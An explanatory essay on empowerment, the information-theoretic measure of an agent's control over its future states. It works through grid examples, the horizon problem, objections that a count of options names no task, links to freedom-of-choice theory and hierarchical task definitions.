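# Empowerment and the choice of tasks: whether an objective that counts options can say what to do

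## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures, in bits, how far an agent's actions can determine what happens to it afterwards. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a quantity that could be computed in the same way for a bacterium, a robot or a board game player, without specifying a goal for the agent. An agent has zero empowerment if all its actions lead to the same result, one bit if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results, and two bits if it can choose among four. Researchers have since built agents whose only objective is to keep their empowerment high, and some now use the measure to study how much power a person retains when an AI system acts alongside them. Researchers disagree about whether a measure defined without a goal can determine what an agent should do.

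### A decision process with the reward left out

The usual setting for empowerment comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. A *state* is a full description of the agent's situation at one moment, such as its position on a map. An *action* is something the agent can do in a given state. *Transition probabilities*, written p(s′ | s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The world is deterministic if every action in every state has exactly one possible result. A *policy* is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions, and the aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy that yields the largest total reward over time.

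The reward function specifies the goal. A human designer has to write it, and Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, note that this typically takes prior knowledge and sometimes subtle design. Empowerment needs states, actions and dynamics but no reward function, so *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from those three alone.

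### Information from actions to outcomes

The definition uses two ideas from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s to describe communication over noisy lines. Both are defined in terms of *entropy*, written H, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a random draw from eight equally likely results has an entropy of three bits.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which one's uncertainty about one thing falls, on average, on learning another. Let A stand for the agent's actions and S′ for the state that results. Then

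$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A),$$

the uncertainty about the result beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows what the agent did. Two quite different worlds give a value of zero. In one the result is always the same, so there was no uncertainty to remove. In the other the result varies, but at random, and knowing the action is no help in predicting it.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always turns left transmits no information, no matter how different the result of turning right would have been. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any distribution over the inputs can achieve, so it depends only on the channel and not on how often each input is used. In empowerment, the input is the agent's present actions, the output is its later state, and the channel is the environment. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality,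 Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes this as the information an agent can send "to its future self".

The *n-step empowerment* of a state s is then

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid S_t = s).$$

Here aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, the maximum is over all probability distributions on such sequences, and S at time t+n is the agent's state when the sequence ends. Empowerment is a property of the state s, so two agents with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment, whatever they intend to do next.

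Definitions of empowerment differ over what counts as the input, and sometimes over the output. The input may be a single action, a sequence of actions the agent commits to in advance (the "open-loop" form above), or a policy that reacts to what happens on the way (the "closed-loop" form). In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use the closed-loop form and take the entire path of states as the output, which gives a value at least as high as the open-loop form. They observe that goals are "completely absent" from the measure in any case.

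### Counting cells on a grid

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), gives a short argument for this. The actions determine the resulting state, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information is H(S′). The entropy of a variable with k possible values is at most log₂ k, reached when all k are equally likely. The agent can make all k reachable states equally likely by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among these sequences with equal probability.

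An agent on a five-by-five board has five actions: stay, or move one cell north, south, east or west. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. From the centre, the five actions lead to five different cells, so the one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. From a corner, two moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying, so only three results are possible and the empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If one cell is a pit with no way out, an agent in it still has five actions, but all five leave it there, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

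The corner also shows why the definition takes a maximum. If the agent picked each of its five actions equally often, it would stay put three times in five, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. The maximising distribution gives the three actions that leave the agent in place a combined probability of one third, which recovers the full 1.58 bits. Jung and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which ninety-nine of a hundred actions have the same result. Equal probabilities yield about 0.08 bits, which suggests almost no choice, while the maximum is one bit because the agent can choose between two outcomes.

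Noise can lower empowerment even when every cell remains reachable. Suppose the floor of the board is slippery, so that from the centre each action leads to the intended cell with probability 0.8 and to each of the other four with probability 0.05. If all actions are equally likely, the uncertainty about the result is still 2.32 bits, but knowing the action now leaves 1.12 bits of uncertainty. Empowerment is the difference, 1.2 bits, which corresponds to about 2.3 (2 to the power 1.2) perfectly controlled outcomes. Empowerment falls to zero if the floor is so slippery that the agent is equally likely to land on any of the five cells whatever it tries, though all five remain possible. Jung and colleagues therefore speak of the *effective* number of successor states. Empowerment counts available outcomes, meaning future states the agent can reliably bring about, not ones that might merely happen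 to it.

With noise, the maximum generally has no simple formula. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal weights on all action sequences. It then repeatedly raises the weight of sequences whose results differ most from the average and lowers the weight of the rest, until the value settles.

The count also depends on the state encoding, the decision about which differences in the world count as different states. The 2005 definition ends the channel at the agent's sensor, so only perceptible effects count. Klyubin and colleagues illustrated this on an unbounded grid containing a box that the agent can push. Over five steps the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. If it senses only its own position, empowerment has this value everywhere, regardless of the box. If it also senses where the box is, each combination of the two positions counts separately,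 and empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. The two cases differ only in the state encoding. The choice still matters in current work. Ji and colleagues restrict the variables over which they compute empowerment, because an agent may otherwise score highly by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless.

### From a score to an objective

Empowerment grades states, and it becomes an objective when the agent prefers states with higher grades. The simplest rule is greedy. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state, computes that state's n-step empowerment, and takes the action with the highest result, or the highest expected result if the world is noisy. On the board, an agent that starts in a corner and looks one step ahead moves along the edge (2 bits) and then into the interior (2.32 bits). Ji and colleagues use a more far-sighted rule, in which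 the agent maximises the summed empowerment of all the states it will visit, with later states counting for less. Such an agent can go through a cramped passage to reach a large room behind it.

This objective is different from the maximisation inside the definition. At the centre of the board, the distribution that achieves channel capacity gives all five actions equal probability, so an agent that followed it would move at random. Salge and colleagues stress that an empowerment-driven agent does not do this. It works out how it *could* affect the world but does not carry all of it out. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also treat the maximising distribution as a device for scoring a state, not as a model of what anyone will do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, uses "empowerment maximisation" for training a policy both to approach the capacity and to visit states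 in which the capacity is high.

### The horizon

The designer has to choose the number of steps n, called the *horizon*, and this choice can change the ranking of states. The table gives the values for the centre and a corner of the five-by-five board, this time without a pit or a slippery floor.

| Horizon n | Centre: cells reachable | Centre: bits | Corner: cells reachable | Corner: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
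| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 25 | 4.64 | 15 | 3.91 |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 | 25 | 4.64 |

Over one step, the centre and the eight cells around it score the same, since each offers five possible results, and a greedy agent that has reached any of them has no reason to go further. Over two steps, the centre is the single best cell. Over eight steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all states score the same and the objective gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

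Salge and colleagues call this last condition the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent powerful enough to reach everything finds no state preferable to any other, and they conclude that empowerment can guide behaviour only if the agent's acting or sensing is limited in some way. They described the choice of limit as a "current research question". A short horizon has the opposite fault, because nothing beyond it affects the score. With a one-step horizon, an open field scores the same as a small room whose walls are one step beyond that horizon. Short horizons also take less computation, since five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten.

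A longer horizon does not always increase empowerment. Jung and colleagues give an example of a noisy world with three states, one of them a trap. From the first state, the effective number of outcomes is 1.71 at one step, 2.17 at two and 2.02 at five. From the second, it stays at exactly 2, even though a growing share of the possible action sequences end in the trap. This is because the maximising distribution over action sequences gives no weight to the redundant ones.

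Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, called the horizon the model's main free variable. A predator that chases its prey spends time and energy, which lowers its empowerment in the short run, but eating lets it live longer and do more, which raises its empowerment over a long horizon. They argue that a long enough horizon can therefore make an agent pursue a specific target that nobody wrote into its objective. The example depends on the prey being useful for almost anything the predator might do later. It also needs a horizon long enough to include the meal, and either a short enough horizon or a large enough world to keep the empowerment scores from levelling out.

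### A utility with no task in it

The 2005 proposal began from a complaint about utility functions, the formulas that define which situations an adaptive system prefers. Designers had to write a new one for each task or body, whereas animals seemed to manage differently. In a second paper that year, *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv argued that a species could hardly evolve the right response to every situation through death alone, since one wrong action may be fatal and populations are often remarkably small. They supposed that during its life an individual might have some general-purpose signal of how well things are going.

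The candidates were the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's status in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. Each is specific to its owner, but having more of it increases the number of things the owner could do. Players of the board game Othello had improved their strategy by seeking a similar quantity, "mobility", which is the number of moves open to a player. Counting moves is too crude in general, because different actions may have the same result and the same action may have different results. Channel capacity accounts for both possibilities.

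Klyubin and colleagues wanted the resulting utility to be *local* and *universal*. Salge and colleagues later added *task-independent*, though the 2005 papers already contain the idea. A local utility requires knowing only what can happen within a limited number of steps from the agent's current state, not a map of the whole world. A universal utility uses the same formula for any agent with sensors and actuators, so an engineer who adds an arm to a robot can still compute it the same way. Task-independence means that nobody outside the agent has to say which states are good or what they mean, which Klyubin and colleagues regarded as the measure's greatest strength. The measure also gives an agent an aversion to death without a special rule, because a dead agent's actions all lead to the same outcome and death therefore scores zero.

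Klyubin and colleagues summed up the measure's practical advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The opening condition matters, since they recommended pursuing status, money or control as a rule of thumb for someone who does not know what to do. Salge and colleagues ask in their survey whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes without having a bottle in mind, and the survey treats this as a sign that people value preparedness in itself. By 2008 Klyubin and colleagues were describing a highly empowered state as a good place to be when a goal suddenly emerges. More specific tasks would be added on top of this universal utility or ultimately emerge from it.

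Empowerment's designers therefore aimed from the start to make it independent of tasks, and they knew this had a drawback. Salge and colleagues warn against using it when the state someone wants the agent to reach is not highly empowered, because an algorithm that maximises empowerment will not seek that state out.

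## The objection that a count of options names no task

Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a poorly empowered goal. In doing so, they concede part of a wider objection, that a count of options cannot determine what an agent should do. People who raise this objection often run three claims together. Suppose a traveller has a rail pass, and someone scores the pass by the number of stations it covers. The score does not determine where the traveller should go (*silence*). If each journey uses up part of the pass, the traveller keeps the highest score by staying at home (*hoarding*). A pass to fifty disused halts also scores higher than a pass to the three largest cities in the country (*indifference to content*). Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. For example, giving large cities more weight would end the indifference, but the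 traveller would still have no destination.

### Silence

On the five-by-five board with a two-step horizon, a greedy agent walks to the centre and stays there. From the centre it can reach thirteen cells, including its own. Its objective ranks those cells only by their empowerment, and the other twelve all have less than the centre, so once the agent arrives, the objective gives it no reason to move to any of them.

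Catenacci Volpi and Polani make this objection in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, although Polani helped invent the measure. They argue that, to survive, organisms must do things that require explicit goals and that empowerment maximisation cannot express. They add that the most empowered state is also the intended one in "unexpectedly many cases", such as balancing a pendulum, a bicycle or a marine vehicle upright. In these cases a designer can do without a reward function, but still has to know that upright is the right result, because the upright position would score just as high if the task were to lay the pendulum down.

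The distribution over actions that attains the capacity does not supply the missing plan, because attaining the capacity requires randomness. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the distribution a "randomisation device" and contrast it with the rational pursuit of a goal. Efficient pursuit of a goal removes the randomness. If a person wants to be in a particular room and goes straight there, an observer who knows the goal learns nothing more from the person's actions.

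The same argument limits how much of the capacity a person can use. A person with one of N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits of the channel's capacity. With four possible goals, that limit is two bits, whether the environment offers three bits or three hundred. The unused remainder measures how far the environment's capacity exceeds what pursuing those goals can use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that it is not a fault in the person's behaviour.

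### Hoarding

Using an option can reduce the number of options left. On the board, moving to the corner lowers the agent's two-step empowerment from 3.70 bits to 2.58. If a designer wants something done in the corner, an agent that maximises two-step empowerment will not do it.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani studied this trade-off by giving an agent a goal and varying the goal's weight against empowerment. The agent lost one point for each step before it reached the goal. Their modified measure computes the capacity only over action distributions with a high enough expected return. On a nine-by-nine grid with slightly unreliable movement, the two-step score averaged 1.93 bits when the goal had no weight. The average fell towards zero as the weight rose, and at the largest weight most cells scored zero because only one good way to proceed remained.

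Part of that fall follows from the definition, since a maximum over some of the distributions cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. Forming an intention does not by itself lower ordinary empowerment, which falls only if pursuing the goal takes the agent through places where it can bring about less.

In a second experiment, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, and the ways around it were considerably longer. With a weight of 0.03 on the goal, the agent stopped at the tunnel entrance and did not take a detour. At 0.04 it went one cell further before stopping, and at 0.17 it went through. In another grid, which had two goals, the agent followed a corridor of highly rated cells between the goals and put off choosing one for as long as it could.

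Commitment does not always lower the score. The predator described by Klyubin and colleagues gains more from its meal than it loses in the chase. A temporary drop also need not deter an agent that sums empowerment over future states, as Ji and colleagues' agent does. Hoarding options is a problem when the goal lies in a dead end, or when reaching it uses up something the agent cannot replace.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani also defend the behaviour. They suggest that an agent may keep its empowerment so that it can use it later on tasks that nobody has assigned yet. They tested this by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps, in 10,000 simulated runs. An agent that had taken a longer but more empowered route did no worse than one that had taken the shortest route to the first goal, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support. They counted returns only after the goal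 moved, so the comparison leaves out how much worse the longer route would have done had the goal stayed where it was.

### Indifference to content

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) want AI systems to protect the power of the people they deal with. They considered measuring that power by channel capacity, but object that this measure lacks a clear interpretation in terms of the capability to attain goals, which they regard as a key aspect of power.

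*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about measuring how much control a person loses. Empowerment meets two of the paper's four requirements, because it needs no assumption about which rewards are likely and it measures steering rather than luck. But it fails as the basis for an index of loss because it has no connection to reward, so nobody can infer from a fall of one bit what the person can still attain "by their own lights". The paper's comparison with a measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows why someone might still prefer a measure without goals. Turner's measure averages the best achievable reward over many possible reward functions, so it depends on an assumption about which of them are likely. It also gives a high score to a state in which rewards arrive whatever the agent does.

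Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expressed the objection as a calculation. In their example, a person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and a board of seven toggles, all switched off. The person wants to be in a particular one of these rooms. At each of three steps, the person has twelve possible actions: trying to enter one of the rooms, trying to flip one of the toggles, or waiting. A robot that does not know the person's goal decides which controls work. Under its *toggle policy*, the toggles work but the person cannot enter any room. Under its *assistance policy*, the person can enter any room, and stays there once inside, but the toggles do not work.

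This world is deterministic, so with the whole path of states as the output, one can find the empowerment by counting the distinguishable paths.

Under the toggle policy, each step has eight distinguishable results. The person can flip any one of seven toggles, or change nothing, since waiting and all four attempts to enter a room have the same effect. This holds whatever the board looks like, so the number of paths over three steps is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. No two sequences of results produce the same path, because a comparison of successive states reveals which toggle moved. The empowerment is

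$$\log_2 8^3 = 3\log_2 8 = 9 \text{ bits}.$$

Under the assistance policy, a path depends only on which room the person enters and when. There are four rooms and three possible moments of entry, which gives twelve paths. The person can also wait in the hub throughout, which adds one. The empowerment is

$$\log_2(4 \times 3 + 1) = \log_2 13 \approx 3.70 \text{ bits}.$$

An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the toggle policy, by a margin of about 5.30 bits. The person cannot attain any of the four goals under that policy, whereas under the other they attain whichever goal they hold, with certainty and in one step. Even the lower score of 3.70 bits is more than the person needs, since picking one room out of four takes only two bits. The other 1.70 bits come from being able to arrive late or not at all.

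The result also holds if the output is only the final state, as in the original definition, rather than the whole path. The toggle policy then allows 64 final states: one with no toggle on, seven with one on, 21 with two and 35 with three. The assistance policy allows five, the hub and the four rooms.

| | Toggle policy | Assistance policy |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable paths | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment, counting paths | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
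| Distinguishable final states | 64 | 5 |
| Empowerment, counting final states | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal held | 0 | 1 |

Proposition 2 of the paper gives the general result. For any number of goals N of at least two, any number of toggles m and any number of steps T, there is an environment of this kind in which the toggle policy scores T log₂(m + 1) and the assistance policy scores log₂(NT + 1). The toggle policy scores higher whenever m is at least N + 1, because the number of toggle paths, (m + 1)ᵀ, is then at least (N + 2)ᵀ. By Bernoulli's inequality, this is at least 1 + T(N + 1), which is more than NT + 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With four goals and three steps, two toggles already give 27 paths against 13.

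The margin grows without limit as steps are added, because each step multiplies the number of toggle paths by m + 1 but adds only N paths under the assistance policy. With four goals, seven toggles and ten steps, toggling gives 30 bits and assistance gives 5.36. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think that real environments share this imbalance, because human goals are few and coarse compared with the number of possible world states. People care whether a room is clean, for example, but not where each particle of dust lies.

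The example is contrived, but they also tested how far the measures diverge in 1,000 randomly generated one-step environments with 50 states each. They compared empowerment with a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The average rank correlation within an environment was 0.58, so the two scores put roughly four in five pairs of states in the same order. They caution that this sample favours agreement, because every outcome in it is a candidate goal and none is worthless to control.

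A defender of empowerment can reply that the problem is the state encoding. If the designer leaves the toggles out of the state, the toggle policy scores zero and the assistance policy keeps its 3.70 bits. This is correct, and Ji and colleagues do a version of it when they restrict the variables. But the designer must first know that the toggles are worthless, which is true only relative to the four goals. The assistance policy would be useless to someone who wanted the toggles to form a certain pattern.

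### The same difficulty in the theory of freedom of choice

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to measure how much freedom a person has. They ask which of two *opportunity sets*, the sets of options from which a person may choose one, offers more freedom. Basteck and Lojkine (2025) point out in *Power and freedom in mechanisms* that this literature developed with little connection to the study of power. It therefore parallels the debate about empowerment but isn't part of it, though Heitzig and Potham do build on the work of the economist Amartya Sen, one of the main contributors to the literature on freedom.

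The central result comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Write A ≽ B if the set A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ∼ B if the two offer the same. The sets are finite and not empty, and the ranking is transitive. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom, so {x} ∼ {y}.
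- *Strict monotonicity*: two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets leaves their order unchanged. If x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

Each axiom looks modest, but the only ranking that satisfies all three ranks sets solely by the number of options they contain.

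The proof that sets of equal size offer equal freedom is by induction. For sets with one option, the claim is indifference between no-choice situations. Suppose the claim holds for all sets with n options, and let A and B have n + 1 options each. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves sets with n options each, which offer equal freedom. By independence, adding the common option back preserves the equality. If A and B share no option, replacing one option of A with one option of B gives a set that shares an option with A and another with B. This set therefore offers the same freedom as each of them, and A ∼ B by transitivity.

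For sets of different sizes, the argument starts from {x, y} ≻ {x}. By independence, adding the same further options to both sides, one at a time, preserves this ranking, so any set offers more freedom when it gains an option. If A is larger than B, then A has a smaller subset with as many options as B. A offers more freedom than that subset, which offers the same freedom as B, so A ≻ B.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it ranks sets of reachable states by size and satisfies the counterparts of all three axioms. Anyone who rejects ranking by size as a measure of freedom therefore has a reason to doubt that deterministic empowerment measures freedom, and can ask which axiom is at fault.

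Sen's objection applies most directly to indifference between no-choice situations. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, cite his work of 1990 and 1991 for the point that the value of the options matters as well as their number. Three options that a person regards as terrible offer less worthwhile freedom than three that the same person regards as excellent. Even when each set has only one option, it is odd to hold, as this condition does, that someone who must accept a terrible outcome is as free as someone who must accept an excellent one. Independence then extends this equality to larger sets. Fayard and colleagues illustrate the objection with a larger and more varied set whose options are each worse than some option in a smaller set.

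The independence axiom has its own difficulty, which Pattanaik and Xu acknowledged. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by blue car. The axioms imply that they are equally free, and that they remain so if each also gets the use of a red car, even though the first person can now choose between two means of transport and the second only between two colours of car. Fayard and colleagues give a similar case, in which ten ways of walking to work count for more than one way of walking and one of cycling.

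They also doubt strict monotonicity. They argue that a person who can walk to work gains nothing from the further option of hopping there on one leg. This example can be disputed, since the person does have one more option. Whether the extra option matters depends on whether freedom is about the absence of obstacles or the chance to live well, which the theorem does not settle.

Some comparisons between sets of options need no judgement of value. If one set contains another, a person who always picks the best available option cannot do worse with the larger set. Basteck and Lojkine prove a similar result for procedures that choose an outcome from people's reported preferences and in which honest reporting is always best. If every relevant outcome is somebody's possible favourite, one procedure gives a person larger sets in this sense than another exactly when it leaves the person at least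 as well off in every case. Such comparisons are often unavailable. The toggle policy allows many patterns in the hub and no rooms, whereas the assistance policy allows rooms and no new patterns. Neither set contains the other, but a count will rank them anyway.

### Two repairs

One repair weights options by the preferences that a reasonable person might have. In a second paper, from 1998, Pattanaik and Xu judged options against a range of such preferences, not only those the person actually holds. In the simplest ranking, an option counts only if at least one of these preferences ranks it best in its set. Hopping to work on one leg then adds nothing to the count, because no reasonable preference ranks it above walking. Fayard and colleagues class this approach as *weighted* counting.

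Counting only the options that are best under some reasonable preference answers Sen only in part. Suppose all reasonable people agree on how to order the three terrible options, and also on how to order the three excellent ones. Only the best option in each set then counts, so the sets tie again at one each. The rule uses preferences to compare options within a set, while Sen's complaint is about comparing the sets themselves. A different rule treats one set as better than another if, for every reasonable preference, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. This rule puts the excellent set ahead. It belongs to a family of approaches that Foster discusses in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* under the heading of plural preferences and "effective freedom". However, it leaves some sets unranked, since reasonable people may disagree about which set has the better best option.

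The other repair counts attributes in place of options. In a theory of diversity published in 2002, Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe gave each attribute a weight and valued a set by the attributes found somewhere in it:

$$v(A) = \sum_{F \cap A \neq \emptyset} \lambda_F.$$

Here F is the group of all options that share some attribute, λ is the weight of that attribute, and the sum runs over the attributes that at least one option in A has. An attribute counts once, no matter how many options have it. In the example of the journey to work, "on foot" and "by bicycle" could each have a weight of 1, and each particular way of travelling could have a weight of 0.05 for being different from the rest. The ten ways of walking would then score 1.5, while one way of walking and one of cycling would together score 2.1. Simple counting is the special case in which each option has one attribute of its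 own and all the weights are equal.

Basteck and Lojkine use a related method, treating two outcomes as the same for a person who would be indifferent between them under every preference that person might have. This merges all 64 patterns on the toggle board into one outcome, so the toggle policy offers no choice. The four rooms remain distinct. The attribute method gives the same result if the patterns have zero weight.

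Both repairs target indifference to content. They still only rank sets of options, so a person who holds the better set has no more guidance than before about which option to take. They also don't prevent hoarding, because a weighted score can also fall when the person uses an option.

They also require information that empowerment's inventors meant to do without. Basteck and Lojkine derive their groups of equivalent outcomes from preferences, and they observe that Nehring and Puppe's attributes come from outside the theory. To apply any of these methods to the toggle board, someone must first specify that no one cares how the toggles are set. In his hierarchical reply, Thomas Ringstrom proposes getting such information from the structure of the state space instead.

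## How hierarchical state spaces define tasks

Ringstrom's reply to the objection combines an account of what a task is with a rule that ranks tasks by how much empowerment they add. He and Paul Schrater give the account of tasks in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, which uses no reward function and describes the agent's world as several linked state spaces. A goal is an event in which the agent's action in one space changes another.

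### Linked spaces

The main example is a honey badger that has to bring honey and flowers to a friend in the north-east corner of a map. A mountain range blocks the way, the pass through it has a locked door, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The badger has to fetch the key before it collects the honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear. It must also avoid a fire and drink at a lake before it dies of thirst.

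The badger's *base-level space* is its position on the map, which its actions change directly. It also has two *high-level spaces*, which change only through events at the base level. One is its level of hydration, and the other is three binary digits that record whether it has the honey, the flowers and the key. To become less thirsty, for example, the badger has to go to the lake and drink.

The *affordance function* F connects the spaces by giving, for each place x and action a, the probability of each possible change α in the high-level spaces. For example, drinking at the lake restores the badger's hydration. In most places, every action has only the default effect of making the badger a little thirstier and leaving its three digits unchanged. The high-level spaces also influence the space of places, since the door opens once the digit for the key is 1.

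With y for hydration and σ for the three digits, the transition probabilities of the whole world are

$$P(\sigma', y', x' \mid \sigma, y, x, a) = \sum_{\alpha_\sigma, \alpha_y} P_\sigma(\sigma' \mid \sigma, \alpha_\sigma)\, P_y(y' \mid y, \alpha_y)\, F(\alpha_\sigma, \alpha_y \mid x, a)\, P_x(x' \mid x, a, \zeta(\sigma)).$$

The last factor moves the badger on the map, and ζ(σ) specifies whether the door is open. F determines which high-level changes the action causes, and each high-level space then updates by its own rules. Keeping the spaces separate greatly reduces the number of states. A map of 100 cells, ten levels of hydration and eight combinations of digits make 8,000 joint states, but the three separate spaces have only 118 states in total. Adding a space with ten levels of body temperature would raise the joint count to 80,000 and the separate total to 128.

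Ringstrom and Schrater derive a list of goals from the affordance function. Each combination of a place, an action and a non-default change gives one goal, so two lakes give two goals and an empty patch of grass gives none. This is more selective than empowerment on a plain map, which counts every reachable cell. However, a board of useless toggles would also produce goals if the designer gave it its own state space.

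Ringstrom and Schrater stipulate that the delivery is the badger's task; the list does not make it so. Given that task, the structure determines much of what else the badger must do. It needs the key because there is no other way through, and water because the journey is long. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws a similar distinction for organisms, between a terminal goal and the instrumental goals that serve it, such as a bacterium's regulation of its temperature. The badger's hierarchy supplies instrumental goals for a terminal goal that Ringstrom and Schrater have already chosen.

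### Success without violation

A *task*, in this account, is a goal condition and the constraints the agent must satisfy while meeting it. A *task Markov decision process* consists of sets of states and actions, transition probabilities P, a goal function and a constraint function. The goal function, f_g(x, a), gives the probability that the agent meets the goal when it takes action a in state x. The constraint function, f_c(x, a), gives the probability that the agent violates no constraint when it does so, so it is 1 on open ground and 0 in a fire.

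The agent maximises the probability of meeting the goal before it violates any constraint. Writing κ(x) for the highest such probability from state x, and leaving out the arguments of f_g and f_c,

$$\kappa(x) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1 - f_g) f_c \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\, \kappa(x') \Big].$$

The first term is the chance that the agent succeeds now without violating a constraint. The second is the chance that it has neither succeeded nor violated a constraint, and goes on to succeed from the next state.

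Suppose a corridor leads from cell A through cell B to a goal at C. Each step takes the agent to the next cell with probability 0.9 and into a fire with probability 0.1. At C both functions equal 1, so κ(C) = 1. In the fire f_c is 0, so κ is 0 as well. Working backwards gives

$$\kappa(B) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9, \qquad \kappa(A) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.81.$$

Ringstrom and Schrater's method also records where and when each success or failure happens. From A, the agent has three possible outcomes: it succeeds after two steps (probability 0.81), burns after one step (0.1), or burns after two steps (0.09).

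If several actions give the same chance of success, the agent takes the one that reaches the goal soonest on average. Since speed only breaks ties, the agent will accept any delay for the slightest gain in safety. If a perfectly safe path of twenty steps also led from A to C, the agent would take it, because its chance of success would be 1 rather than 0.81. A conventional agent that receives a reward of 1 at C, worth 5 per cent less for each step of delay, would value the safe path at 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, and the corridor at 0.81 × 0.95², about 0.73, so it would risk the fire. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their criterion encourages excessive caution and are working on a better treatment of risk. The criterion also gives every violation the same weight, so it treats a singed paw as equal to the badger's death.

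### From sub-policies to a plan

For each goal on its list, the agent computes a *sub-policy*, a policy that has a stopping rule and serves as one part of a plan. Reinforcement learning researchers call this an "option". The sub-policy ends when the agent meets the goal, violates a constraint or can no longer succeed.

The sub-policy for reaching the lake treats the honey, the flowers and the key as forbidden places, so the badger's digits cannot change on the way. Only the default effects occur until it drinks, so the agent can predict its high-level states from the length of the trip alone. If hydration falls by one level per step, a badger that sets out at level 10 and walks seven steps arrives at level 3, whichever route it takes.

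These predictions make up the *goal kernel*, a model that takes a state and a sub-policy and returns the probability of each state and time at which the sub-policy could end. The agent evaluates a sequence of sub-policies by feeding the predicted outcomes of each one into the prediction for the next. For example, it gets through two of the corridors above in succession with probability 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. To find a plan, the agent searches a tree of such sequences.

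In the badger's world, each move goes in the intended direction 95 per cent of the time. The plan that Ringstrom and Schrater report completes the delivery with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The search discarded one alternative because it led to a combination of digits from which the badger could not complete the task, and another because the badger was certain to die of thirst.

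The example is meant to show that the agent can predict how its plan might fail, although a plan that fails seven times in ten is a poor one. A single score can hide this information. If success earns a reward of 1 and a violation earns −1, the badger's plan has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A plan that never succeeds and violates a constraint four times in ten has the same expected reward.

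The plan is also a fixed sequence, so the badger cannot choose a different next step after seeing where the last one left it. Ringstrom and Schrater leave adaptive planning under uncertainty to future work. They prove that their search can find a solution, where one exists, if the world is deterministic and the agent has a sub-policy for every place and final action, or if the high-level spaces never change by themselves. The badger's moves are uncertain and its thirst grows with time, so neither proof covers its problem.

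### Giving places a meaning

A map coordinate gives no indication of what the agent can do there. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore insert *features*, such as "lake", between places and their effects:

$$F(\alpha \mid x, a) = \sum_\psi H^\alpha(\alpha \mid \psi)\, H^\psi(\psi \mid x, a).$$

The function on the right gives the features ψ of a place and action, and the other gives the high-level change that those features produce. Either can change without the other. If the lake dries up and a spring appears elsewhere, the agent has to update where the water is, but it still knows that drinking water restores hydration. It can also reuse any sub-policy it already has for reaching the spring. The same routes can serve different tasks when the places along them acquire different features. In one of the paper's examples, such a remapping makes a previously impossible task possible.

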